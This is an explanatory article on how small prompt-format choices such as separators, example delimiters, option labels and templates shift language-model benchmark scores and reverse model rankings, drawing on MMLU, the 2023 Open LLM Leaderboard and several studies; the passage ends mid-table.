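# How trivial prompt formatting choices change the ranking of language models

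## From a benchmark question to a score and a rank

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Developers and outside evaluators run a model on the questions and publish the share it gets right as its score. Leaderboards then rank models by score. Researchers use these rankings to decide which training method works better, and companies cite them in advertisements.

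A language model accepts only text, so whoever runs a benchmark has to turn each question into text, called the prompt. They must decide, for example, whether to put the word "Question:" in front, whether to label the first option "A." or "A)", and whether to put a blank line between solved examples. The prompt format is everything in the prompt that can change without changing the question or its correct answer. Changing the format affects some models' scores much more than others', so one model can beat another in one format and lose to it in a different one. This is called a rank reversal.

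### One question in two formats

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, with four options per question. One of its algebra questions asks for the degree of the field extension Q(√2, √3, √18) over Q and offers 0, 4, 2 and 6. The answer is 4, option B, because √18 equals 3√2 and so does not enlarge the field. The dataset stores the question, the options and the answer key as three entries in one row.

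A harness is the software, with its settings, that turns such rows into a score. The non-profit lab EleutherAI maintains a widely used one, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, and describes its steps in *Concepts & Architecture*. The program inserts each row into a template (a fixed pattern with gaps for the question and options), sends the result to the model, cleans up the response and compares it with the key. It then averages the results over all rows.

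Two templates for the algebra question follow. An engineer who ran MMLU for Meta's LLaMA models posted the layout on the left in a forum thread, *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*. EleutherAI's harness used the layout on the right in January 2023, as shown in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post by Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models. Bold type marks every character that differs, with ␣ for a space and ↵ for a line break. The question's wording is the same in both, so the table gives only its opening.

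| LLaMA layout | January 2023 harness layout | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Find the degree … | **Question:␣**Find the degree … | 10 characters |
| (no line) | **Choices:↵** | 9 characters |
| A. 0 | A. 0 | none |
| B. 4 | B. 4 | none |
| C. 2 | C. 2 | none |
| D. 6 | D. 6 | none |
| Answer: | Answer: | none |

The two differ by nineteen characters. Another program, EvalScope, prints the same question with "A)" instead of "A." and adds an instruction to reason step by step. The current version of EleutherAI's harness has at least eight settings for the format of a multiple-choice prompt, including the label before the question, the style of the option labels, the characters between options and the text that asks for the answer. EleutherAI's *Prompt Formats* lists the settings with their defaults. Three plausible values for each of eight settings would give 6,561 formats.

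Evaluators seldom send the question alone. For MMLU, they usually put five solved questions before it, called few-shot examples, each in the same template with the correct letter filled in, so the nineteen characters occur six times. If the prompt is longer than the model can take, the harness has to cut it, normally from the beginning, so a model with a short limit may lose some of its examples. For a model trained to converse, the harness can also wrap everything in a chat template, which puts special markers around user and assistant messages. In EleutherAI's harness, turning on the chat template also removes the space before each answer, according to EleutherAI's *Chat Templates*.

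Next, a program called a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are pieces of text between one character and a whole word long, and replaces each with a number. The model uses this series of numbers to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Adding "Choices:" to the prompt changes the series, so it can change all of these probabilities.

Suppose the correct answer is B, and after "Answer:" in the LLaMA layout a model gives B a probability of 0.36 and C 0.33 (the numbers are invented). Under likelihood scoring, the harness takes the most probable option as the model's answer, so it marks the question correct. In the other layout, B gets 0.33 and C gets 0.36, so the harness marks it wrong. If B had started at 0.90, the same shift would not have changed the result. Format changes mainly affect questions where the top two options have nearly equal probabilities, and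 two models with the same overall accuracy can have very different numbers of these questions.

The alternative is generation scoring, in which the model writes an answer and the harness extracts the letter. The two methods can score the same response differently. In Hugging Face's illustration, the most probable next token is "Zygote", which is not one of the options. A harness that compares only the probabilities of the four letters still marks the response correct if the right letter is the most probable of the four, but a harness that scores the generated text marks it wrong.

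Each question now has a 1 or a 0, and the score is the average, which can be calculated in more than one way. MMLU's official script averages over all questions, but some evaluators average the 57 subject scores, which gives small subjects the same weight as large ones (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, 2024). The choice shifts results by several percentage points. Hugging Face's leaderboard used the average of subject scores, as a staff member explained in the thread *MMLU reproducibility issue* (2023).

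### When a change preserves the meaning

All of this matters only if the two prompts have the same meaning, and no program can verify that in general. Biderman and colleagues, who develop EleutherAI's harness, call this the "Key Problem". The best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being evaluated.

One way to avoid this problem is to allow only changes that could hardly alter the meaning. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a small grammar for prompts. A field consists of a name such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and the text itself. Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same fields, names and arrangement. Separators, spacing, capitalization and the numbering style of lists may vary, but no word may be replaced with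 a synonym.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, test a wider range of changes, including typing errors, merged words and paraphrases. They require each change to preserve the correct answer and all the information needed to reach it. In their check, 99.8 percent of the judged cases kept all crucial information. A language model did most of the judging, which reintroduces the Key Problem, though three experts also labelled samples of the riskiest changes. Typing errors remain arguable because a garbled word may be recoverable and still make the question harder, for people as well as models.

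Leaving the answer options out of the prompt can count as a change of format or a change of task, depending on what the benchmark is meant to measure. In this cloze style, the prompt contains only the question, and the harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer texts. The correct answer stays the same, but the model can no longer compare the options with each other. Biderman and colleagues tried both styles on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Showing lettered options raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1 to 72.4 percent and lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2 to 25.9 percent, about what guessing would give.

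Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, offer a practical rule that avoids the question of meaning. If a setting is part of the published result's name, as the number of examples is in "two-shot accuracy", each value of the setting defines a separate measurement. If it is not, and its values are interchangeable, the setting is noise to average over. Researchers don't report "accuracy with a colon after the word Answer", so the rule treats the colon as noise.

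### Which part of a score can reorder models

In the forum thread about MMLU, one participant argued that the absolute numbers hardly matter, because every model gets the same prompt and so their relative quality survives. Another, apparently one of the harness's developers, agreed that the prompt shouldn't matter, and added that if it did, this would condemn the benchmarks. The argument is sound under one condition, which becomes visible once the score is split into parts:

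score = model effect + format effect + model-format interaction + sampling error

The model effect is how well the model does on average across formats. The format effect is how much a format raises or lowers all models together. The interaction is whatever a format does to one model beyond that common shift, and the sampling error comes from testing on a limited set of questions. This split comes from generalizability theory, a branch of psychological measurement that studies people and tasks instead of models and formats. *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement* gives the standard version, which combines interaction and error into one residual.

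Subtract model B's score from model A's in the same format, and the format effect drops out, since it is the same number for both:

gap = (difference in model effects) + (difference in interactions) + (difference in sampling errors)

If a format lowers every model's score by exactly five points, the ranking does not change. Model effects are also constant across formats, so only sampling error and the interaction between model and format can reverse the order of two models. The format effect still matters to anyone who needs a score to reach a fixed threshold. Measurement theorists describe this as the distinction between absolute and relative error, as *A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs* explains.

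Take an invented case. Model A scores 70 and model B 68 in format 1; in format 2 they score 64 and 67. Leaving sampling error aside for the moment, the four scores split up like this:

| | Model effect | Format effect | Interaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, format 1 | 67.0 | +1.75 | +1.25 | 70 |
| B, format 1 | 67.5 | +1.75 | −1.25 | 68 |
| A, format 2 | 67.0 | −1.75 | −1.25 | 64 |
| B, format 2 | 67.5 | −1.75 | +1.25 | 67 |

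Format 2 is harder for both models, by 3.5 points on average, but that alone would have left A ahead. The interaction between model and format is smaller than the format effect in every row, yet it causes all the reordering because the models are only half a point apart to begin with.

The gap between two real models can change much more. Li and Ni tested small open models on ARC-Easy, another set of science questions, averaging over 16 combinations of instruction wording and option order. With no examples in the prompt, Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 points. With two examples, it led by 16.6 points. Most of the change came from a sharp drop in the Llama model's score, and its accuracy recovered from 0.67 to 0.89 when they supplied the same two examples as earlier turns of a conversation instead of as running text. Formatting therefore affected the gap, although the zero-example and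 two-example results might look like different tests because their rule treats the number of examples as a named setting.

Giving every model the same prompt removes the format effect from the comparison but not the interaction between model and format. Using the same prompt also isn't always possible. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, tried to run one MMLU prompt on all major models with HELM, Stanford's harness. Anthropic's interface rejected prompts for Claude 2 that lacked its own conversational layout, and Claude 3 replied in full sentences until they added an instruction to answer with a single letter. The scores they measured were up to 5.0 points lower than those the developers had reported. Claude 2.1 led Qwen1.5-72B by one point in the published scores but trailed it by 3.9 in the rerun, though differences other than the prompt may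 have contributed.

Papers on this topic often report a model's spread, which Sclar and colleagues define as its best score minus its worst over a set of formats. In the invented example, the spread is 6 points for A and 1 point for B. Because spread describes one model at a time, it doesn't show whether ranks change. Two models with spreads of 10 points keep their order if their scores rise and fall together, and two models half a point apart can switch places even if their spreads are only 1 point.

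Rank correlation compares whole orderings. Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is how many places a model moves between the two lists. Identical orders give 1 and exactly opposite orders give −1. Kendall's version counts pairs: the share of pairs in the same order in both lists minus the share in opposite order. Both treat a swap between near-equals like a swap between models ten points apart, so a rank correlation needs the gaps beside it.

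### Telling a reversal from chance

A's two-point lead in format 1 might be luck. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes two sources of such luck. Prediction noise arises when a model gives different answers to the same question on different runs. Data noise arises because the benchmark's questions are a sample, and another equally good sample could have produced different scores. A model that always gives the same answer to a given question has no prediction noise but still has data noise.

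Both models answer the same questions, and a good test makes use of that. Most questions are easy for both or hard for both and say nothing about which is better. What counts is *b*, the number that only A gets right, and *c*, the number that only B gets right. On *n* questions the gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p - g^2}{n}}$$

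where *p* is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right and *g* is the gap. Suppose the models differ in this way on 20 percent of 1,000 questions. The term *g*² is negligible for a gap of two or three points, so the standard error is √(0.20/1000) = 0.014, or about 1.4 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give about 2.1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired calculation wherever practicable, since the gain in precision costs nothing. The 20 percent is also realistic. Wang found that on many benchmarks the variance of the paired difference is close to accuracy times one minus accuracy, which at 70 percent accuracy is 0.21.

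McNemar's test turns the same counts into a verdict. In the form that *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5 percent of the time if the models were equally good. In format 1, A's two-point lead means *b* = 110 and *c* = 90, and the statistic is 1.8. In format 2, B's three-point lead means 85 against 115, and it is 4.2. B's lead passes and A's does not, so the invented reversal is weaker than it looked. The five-point swing between formats is a separate matter. If chance affected the two gaps independently, the swing would have a standard error of 2.0 points, and five points is two and a half times that. One can have decent evidence that the format matters to the comparison without knowing that A is really ahead in format 1.

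Sclar and colleagues applied this kind of test to reversals they observed on tasks with 1,000 questions each. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other model led by at least two points in another format with probability 0.141. Both leads were statistically significant in 76 percent of those reversals. Reversals between LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B were about as frequent, and both leads were significant in 47 percent of them. Both percentages are higher than chance alone would produce.

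A longer benchmark would not help much. Ten times as many questions would cut the 1.4 points to about 0.45 but leave the interaction as large as before. Wang counts prompt formatting among the sources of prediction noise, which is reasonable for an evaluator who draws a new format for every run and averages the results. On a leaderboard that keeps one format for years, the interaction consistently favors some models over others.

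### The Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023

The problem became widely visible in 2023. Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, on EleutherAI's harness. Users noticed that LLaMA-65B's MMLU score there was far below the figure in Meta's paper. Hugging Face then ran eight models through three implementations of the test: the original code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, Stanford's HELM, and the January 2023 version of EleutherAI's harness. The questions were identical. The scores, in percent, were these:

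| Model | Original | HELM | Harness | Harness minus original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 | −14.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 | −12.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 | −3.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 | −9.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 | −0.9 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 | +7.1 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 | +7.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 | +9.6 |

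The harness scored models 2.1 points lower on average than the original code. If every model had shifted by that amount, no ranks would have changed, but the individual shifts ranged from −14.8 to +9.6 points. LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by 7.8 points under the original code but trailed it by 3.9 under the harness, which put Falcon-40B in first place. Five of the 28 pairs of models changed order, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.79.

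Some of those swaps mean little. The bottom three models in the original column score close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Biderman and colleagues also report 95 percent intervals of about 0.7 to 0.8 points either way for single MMLU scores, which is as large as the gap between GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon-7B. Sampling error of that size does not explain the swap at the top.

It is less clear how much of the difference came from the prompt. The harness omitted a line naming the subject, which the other two implementations included, and added "Choices:". The three also marked answers differently. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters, HELM checked which letter the model generated, and the harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both letter and text. In another thread, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, users blamed a fault in the harness's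 tokenization that hurt LLaMA models in particular. Hugging Face swapped whole implementations, so its results don't show how much each change contributed. But HELM and the original code agreed closely on the larger LLaMA models, despite an added "Question:" and an extra space, which suggests that the marking or the fault lowered the harness's scores more than the prompt's wording did.

EleutherAI's contributors changed the harness to match the original Berkeley code, and Hugging Face reran the leaderboard. In 2023, a staff member closed the users' thread by saying that the leaderboard now had "the correct results", meaning results that agreed with the Berkeley code. Hugging Face's own post had called the choice of a best method "a tricky question" and left it open. The leaderboard later replaced MMLU because models had reached the human baseline on it, as Hugging Face's *Performances are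 plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains.

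## Separators between fields and between examples

Two groups of researchers have isolated the effect of punctuation, which Hugging Face's comparison couldn't do. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied the separators inside each question, meaning the characters between a field's name and its text (the colon in "Passage:") and those between one field and the next. In 2025, another group varied only the example delimiter, the character between one few-shot example and the next. Both found effects large enough to change which of two models looks better. The second group also claimed that changing the delimiter can put any model in the lead, but their full MMLU tables don't support this.

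### The grammar of equivalent formats

In the grammar that Sclar and colleagues use, each field has the form

$$f(d)\;s\;\langle \text{text}\rangle$$

where *d* is the field's name, *f* sets its capitalization, *s* is the separator, and the last part is a gap for the question's own words. A string *c* joins one field to the next. In the format "Passage: … || Answer: …", the names are "Passage" and "Answer", *s* is a colon and a space in both fields, and *c* is a pair of vertical bars with a space on each side. Lists have their own rule, because a label such as "Option (A)" also has a numbering style and a wrapper around the number. The researchers allowed six numbering styles (Arabic numerals, capital letters, small letters and three kinds of Roman numeral) and six wrappers, including "(A)", "A." and "[A]".

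A few further rules keep the formats natural. Separators that are the same in the original format must change together. Fields that share a line may not contain line breaks. When the option labels change from A and B to I and II, the instruction that mentions them changes too. Each test starts from the task's original format and uses only formats equivalent to it.

### Searching for the best and worst format

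Testing 320 formats on 2,500 questions each would take 800,000 model calls. FormatSpread, a program by Sclar and colleagues, can estimate the spread to within 2 points with a twentieth as many calls. It treats the search as a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces many slot machines with unknown payout rates and wants to find the best one without spending too many coins on the rest. Here each format is a machine, and its payout rate is the model's accuracy in that format.

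For each format, the program keeps a Beta distribution, which is a probability distribution over the model's true accuracy in that format. Its two parameters, α and β, work like counts of right and wrong answers, and its mean is α/(α + β). The program initially sets β to 5 and chooses α so that the mean equals the model's accuracy in the original format. If that accuracy is 60 percent, α is 7.5.

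In each round, the program draws one random value from every format's distribution, picks the format with the highest draw and tests it on a batch of new questions. If the model gets 14 of 20 questions right, α rises by 14 and β by 6, which gives a Beta(21.5, 11) distribution with a mean of 66 percent. This method, called Thompson sampling, uses most of the questions on formats that have done well so far, but a format with few tests has a wide distribution and still sometimes gets a high draw.

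Thompson sampling uses half of the model calls to find the best format and half to find the worst. The second half keeps the counts from the first and tests the format with the lowest draw in each round. In a trial with 320 formats and 51,200 model calls, this method came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the calls equally among the formats came within 4 points.

### Results on the models of 2023

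Sclar and colleagues tested models on 19 multiple-choice and 34 classification tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. They tried ten random formats per task, keeping the few-shot examples and their order fixed. Across models and numbers of examples, the median spread between formats was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

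An evaluator who picks one format at random seldom gets the best or worst score, so the standard deviation is a better guide than the extremes to how much the choice of format matters. Across 500 formats on LLaMA-2-7B, the median task had a standard deviation of about 4 points.

The spread also depends on how many formats are tested. Going from 10 to 20 formats would raise it by at least 5 points on about 17 percent of tasks. With 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2, though the researchers had to score its generated text because they could not see its probabilities. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, and later ones may react differently.

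The same experiment produced the reversals between LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B described earlier. They occur because a format's quality hardly carries over from one model to another. A format that beat another on LLaMA-2-7B also beat it on LLaMA-2-13B in 57.5 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Even between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the better format was the same in only 61.1 percent of cases. Much of a separator's effect on these models is therefore interaction, in the sense used earlier.

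Very small edits can have large effects. The following four come from different tasks, with accuracy in percent under likelihood scoring:

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the colon after "passage" and "answer" with a space | 4.3 | 82.6 |
| Add a space after "Passage::" and "Answer::" | 7.6 | 63.8 |
| Remove the space after "input::" and "output::" | 41.8 | 61.6 |
| Write "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" in small letters | 61.4 | 71.4 |

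The first task is to sort short passages into four kinds of stereotype, so guessing would score about 25 percent, much better than 4.3. A model could score 4.3 by nearly always choosing the same rare category, in which case the format has changed which label the model tends to choose more than its ability to interpret the passages.

In the second and third edits, a space after a double colon helps on one task and hurts on another. Whether an edit helps or hurts can also depend on how the researchers score the answers. When they checked the generated text instead of the probabilities, the first two edits both lowered accuracy. With this scoring, accuracy was 61.2 percent with colons after "passage" and "answer" and 33.2 percent with spaces.

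Most edits have a much smaller effect than this. Single edits changed accuracy by at least 5 points in 11 percent of cases under likelihood scoring, and in 24 percent when the researchers graded generated text.

Sclar and colleagues also tested whether a series of small format edits in one direction moves accuracy steadily up or down. They built chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last, and counted how often accuracy rose twice or fell twice. Of the six possible orders of three numbers, two rise or fall throughout, so chance gives 33.3 percent. They observed 32.4 percent on multiple-choice tasks and 33.6 percent on the others.

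Noise may explain part of this result. Each accuracy came from 250 questions, so the standard error is up to about 3 points, and most edits moved accuracy by less than 5 points. Still, there is no sign that a search could progress through a series of small improvements, which is why FormatSpread samples formats at random. An evaluator can't assume that a format will score similarly to a tested one just because they differ by one character.

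Some individual features have a consistent influence on accuracy. For each task, the researchers grouped the scores of 500 formats on LLaMA-2-7B by the value of one feature and checked whether the groups overlapped. The separator between a field's name and its text had the clearest effect. On 22 percent of tasks, at least two separators produced accuracy ranges that did not overlap, excluding outliers. The same was true of numbering styles on 10 percent of tasks and of the strings between fields on 1 percent. Capitalization and the wrappers around list numbers never produced separate ranges, although changing them in a particular format could still affect accuracy.

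### One character between examples

The 2025 study of example delimiters ran EleutherAI's harness with each of 30 characters between the few-shot examples, using the line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. When the delimiter is an exclamation mark, the next question follows it on the same line. The set excludes the blank line, a common choice in practice, because it takes two characters.

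The main results are for four instruction-tuned open models and GPT-4o on MMLU. The table gives their scores in percent for six of the delimiters and the spread over all 30.

| Delimiter | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclamation mark | 48.0 | 65.0 | 60.2 | 80.2 | 61.0 |
| Line break | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.0 | 80.1 | 67.1 |
| Hash sign | 38.8 | 41.5 | 49.2 | 77.2 | 77.6 |
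| Dollar sign | 43.4 | 40.1 | 44.6 | 79.0 | 73.4 |
| Colon | 41.4 | 55.0 | 36.4 | 69.6 | 48.9 |
| Question mark | 34.1 | 43.9 | 30.8 | 66.3 | 33.0 |
| Spread over all 30 | 18.3 | 25.0 | 29.4 | 16.1 | 45.6 |

(The paper's own summary gives Qwen a spread of 23.5, but it overlooks the dollar sign.)

The three small models' scores vary by 18 to 29 points across the 30 delimiters, far more than MMLU's sampling error of less than a point. But their scores are low for this test. Llama-3.1-8B averages 39.8 percent, less than the 47.0 percent that the much older LLaMA-13B scored under the original MMLU code. An evaluator who saw Gemma-2-9B score 30.8 percent, not far above guessing, would probably suspect a fault in the prompt and fix it. The full spread therefore overstates how far a careful evaluator's results could be off.

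The exclamation mark was the best delimiter for three of the four open models and second best for the other, but it was the third worst for GPT-4o. The researchers could not get probabilities from GPT-4o, so they scored its generated answers instead. They had to rewrite the extraction rule after the harness's own rule extracted answers incorrectly. Some of GPT-4o's 45.6-point spread may come from answers that the new rule still missed. Leaving out the two lowest scores, for the colon and the question mark, reduces the spread to 17.6 points.

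Results on the other two benchmarks vary widely. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Llama-3.1-70B's scores ranged from 35.0 to 74.9 percent, while Qwen2.5-7B's ranged only from 77.6 to 82.6. On ARC Challenge, Qwen's spread was 1.8 points, and Gemma had the largest, at 10.5. Perhaps the effects on ARC were small because the harness used the cloze style, which does not show the answer options. Qwen scored 48 percent on ARC, close to Mistral-7B's cloze-style score in the comparison by Biderman and colleagues.

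In a further test, the researchers replaced the category names in Banking77, a set of customer queries to a bank, with meaningless labels, so that a model could learn them only from the examples in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy could be as low as 20 percent or as high as 80 percent, depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples. The difference remained as the number of examples rose from two to ten.

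### Can any model take the lead?

In the MMLU tables from the paper's first version, when every model gets the same delimiter, Qwen2.5-7B leads the three small models under 25 delimiters and Gemma-2-9B leads under the other five (the hash sign, dollar sign, ampersand, semicolon and line break). Llama-3.1-8B never leads, and comes closest with a closing brace, 1.2 points behind Qwen. Adding the 70B model weakens the claim further, because it beats all three small models by at least 12 points under every delimiter.

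The claim holds for the three small models if each can use a different delimiter. Llama scores 52.0 with a line break, compared with 40.1 for Qwen with a dollar sign and 30.8 for Gemma with a question mark. But this comparison no longer gives the models the same test.

Each pair of small models changes order under at least one of the 30 delimiters. Llama beats Gemma under nine of them and Qwen under one, the dollar sign. Qwen leads Gemma by 18.6 points with a colon but trails it by 7.7 points with a hash sign. Few people would choose a dollar sign or a hash sign, but a line break is an ordinary choice. With a line break, Gemma ranks first, although it trails Qwen by 6.4 points on average across all 30 delimiters.

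After each model's own average is subtracted from the 90 scores of the three small models, about three fifths of the remaining variation is common to all three and two fifths is specific to individual models. More than half of the common part comes from two delimiters, the exclamation mark and the line break, which work well for all three models. Without these two delimiters, about two fifths of the variation is common and three fifths is model-specific.

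The ranking is much more stable on the other benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, Gemma, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B rank in that order under all 30 delimiters. Llama-3.1-70B leads them under 29, but with a line break Gemma scores about 9 points above its average and leads by 0.2 points, a difference too small to mean anything by itself. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen ranks first of the four models under 28 delimiters and Gemma under the other two.

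Multimodal models, which take images as well as text, provide a clearer counterexample. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested seven of them on MM-Bench, a set of questions about pictures. It used 48 formats, combining three separators between the options, four ways of punctuating the labels and four kinds of label. Qwen-2.5-VL came first in every format, though its lead over the second-best model ranged from 0.10 to 3.84 points, and some of these margins were too small to mean much.

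### Telling the model which delimiter to expect

The delimiter study also tested a simple remedy, which was to add a line before the examples stating which character separates them. This raised the average score of all three models given the added line, on all three benchmarks. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 49.7 to 63.9 percent, Llama-3.1-70B from 73.7 to 76.5 and Llama-3.1-8B from 39.8 to 42.7. The largest gains were on CommonsenseQA, where the two Llama models gained 25.6 and 27.9 points.

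The MMLU figures are more reliable than those for CommonsenseQA and ARC. MMLU prompts in the harness already open with a line that introduces the questions, and the researchers only inserted the delimiter into it. For CommonsenseQA and ARC they added a whole new line, which on CommonsenseQA also tells the model that multiple-choice questions with answers will follow. Some of the gain there may come from having any introduction. A control with the same line but no mention of the delimiter would show how much.

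They describe naming the delimiter in the prompt as a boost to robustness, but it did not consistently reduce the spread in scores between delimiters. Their full tables show that the spread fell in five of the nine combinations of model and benchmark and rose in four. Qwen's spread on MMLU fell from 25.0 to 15.7 points, and Llama-3.1-70B's on CommonsenseQA fell from 40.0 to 17.9. But Llama-3.1-8B's spread on CommonsenseQA grew from 29.1 to 46.4, because the added line helped with most delimiters and hardly at all with the underscore. Naming the delimiter takes little effort and seems to raise average scores, but the choice of delimiter still matters.

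As a second remedy, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on Tulu, an open collection of instructions and replies, in two ways. One run used the normal chat template, and the other replaced the template's line breaks with random characters in the hope that the model would learn to ignore them. They concluded that the random characters did not help, and suggested that the training data contained too little text resembling a prompt with solved examples.

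The delimiter barely affected the model from the ordinary run, whose MMLU scores ranged from 57.0 to 58.1 percent over the same 30 characters. Its worst score was 5 points above the best that Llama-3.1-8B, a model more than twice its size, achieved with any of them. On CommonsenseQA its spread was 2.2 points, compared with 29.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. The model from the random run had a spread of 2.2 points on MMLU, and its average was about 2 points lower than that of the ordinary run.

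The experiment is a poor test of random delimiters because there was almost no sensitivity to remove. It does show that large delimiter effects aren't inevitable for a small model. Comparing the same 3B model before and after fine-tuning would show whether fine-tuning produced this stability or the model already had it.

### Why a separator matters

No one has a full explanation. One clue is that the model's internal activity strongly reflects the prompt's format. Sclar and colleagues recorded the output of LLaMA-2-7B's last internal layer just before it answered, and trained a separate program to identify the format from that output. Using 100 summary dimensions, the program identified which of ten formats the prompt used at least 98 percent of the time on every task. When they kept only the two main dimensions, tasks whose formats were easier to tell apart also tended to have larger spreads,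 with moderate correlations of 0.42 for prompts with one example and 0.56 for prompts with five.

To explain why delimiters affect accuracy, the delimiter study examined what the model attends to. It used a dictionary lookup task, where the prompt lists key-value pairs and the model has to return the value for one key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0 to 95 percent depending on the delimiter. The researchers then compared a line break with a space using feature ablation, which removes one part of the input at a time and measures how much the output changes. By this measure, the key the model needed scored 25 percent higher with the line break, a difference far beyond chance.

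The researchers call these numbers attention scores and conclude that a good delimiter steers attention to the relevant part of the prompt. But ablation measures how much a piece of text influences the output, not the attention weights inside the network. A model that answers correctly more often also has to depend more on the right key, whatever the reason for its success. The test is consistent with the explanation but doesn't show why a line break should have this effect when a space doesn't.

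The line break may work well for the open models because it is common in training data. In the Tulu data, it made up 67 percent of the delimiter characters that the researchers counted. Its frequency would not explain why GPT-4o scored higher with 24 of the other 29 characters.

Another possible explanation is prompt length. *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a similar lookup task with 40 pairs and varied characters such as hyphens, colons and ampersands. Some of these made the tokenizer split the text into more tokens, and accuracy tended to fall as the token count rose (a correlation of −0.82). Length may well matter in a long list with a delimiter in every entry, but it can hardly explain the MMLU results, where swapping one character for another between a handful of examples adds or removes very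 few tokens.

Recent work still finds lookup tasks of this kind sensitive to punctuation. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) tested whether a model could work out from examples in the prompt that it should return the marked word in a list. The mark was a hash sign, an asterisk or brackets, and the choice changed accuracy so much that the researchers preferred a graded measure, based on the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A small shift in that probability changes the graded measure only slightly, but it can turn a right answer into a wrong one when the task is scored by accuracy.

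### A test that found no significant effect

Jeoung, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PROMPTPRISM*, reached the opposite conclusion, that models are robust to changes in delimiters. They separated the components of a prompt, such as the instruction, the examples and the question, with a blank line, a single line break, a row of hash signs, a tab or other white space, and found no statistically significant differences.

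Unlike the other two experiments, theirs tested delimiters between the components of a prompt. Such a delimiter occurs only a few times in a prompt and doesn't have to show where one solved example ends and the next begins, so their conclusion may not apply to delimiters between examples, even if it is right for components.

The results give little support even to the narrower conclusion. The test covered two models and one task, writing a missing piece of a short story, scored by how much the output overlaps with a reference answer. Llama-3.2-3B scored 47.2 with a blank line and 33.5 with a tab, its worst delimiter. The tab was the best delimiter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 57.1 with it and 51.3 with hash signs, its worst.

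The differences were not statistically significant because the scores were so noisy. Jeoung and colleagues used ten test questions per task, each with five versions of the prompt, and reported standard deviations as large as 13 points. A test of that size can detect a drop as large as Claude's, from 56.5 to 13.5 when they moved the question to the middle of the prompt, but it can easily miss a ten-point difference, which would be more than enough to reorder two models.

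## The order and labels of answer options

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question changes which answer many models choose. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Easy. The question is which type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options are "A. heat", "B. light", "C. solar" and "D. electrical". Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, correctly chose A. The researchers then rotated the four texts so that each appeared once beside each letter. The model chose A every time, so its answers in the other three orders were "electrical", "solar" and "light". In those orders it still gave "heat" a probability of 0.32 to 0.44, so its bias toward A only had to outweigh a modest preference for the right answer.

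Two biases could produce this behavior. Position bias is a preference for a place in the list, such as the first line. Label bias is a preference for a token, such as "A". Ordinary prompts always pair the same label with the same position. *PageRecall* (2026) reports that a question-answering system chose D for 22 of 50 questions, about twice as often as its developers expected. D was always the last option, so they couldn't tell whether the system preferred the label or the position.

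### How a bias changes the score and the ranking

Take an invented benchmark of 1,000 questions with four options each. Model X knows the answer to 600 and chooses A for the rest. Model Y knows 620 and chooses D for the rest. Their scores depend on where the correct answers to the remaining questions are:

| Correct answers to the remaining questions | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 25% at A, 25% at D | 70.0 | 71.5 |
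| 30% at A, 20% at D | 72.0 | 69.6 |
| 20% at A, 30% at D | 68.0 | 73.4 |
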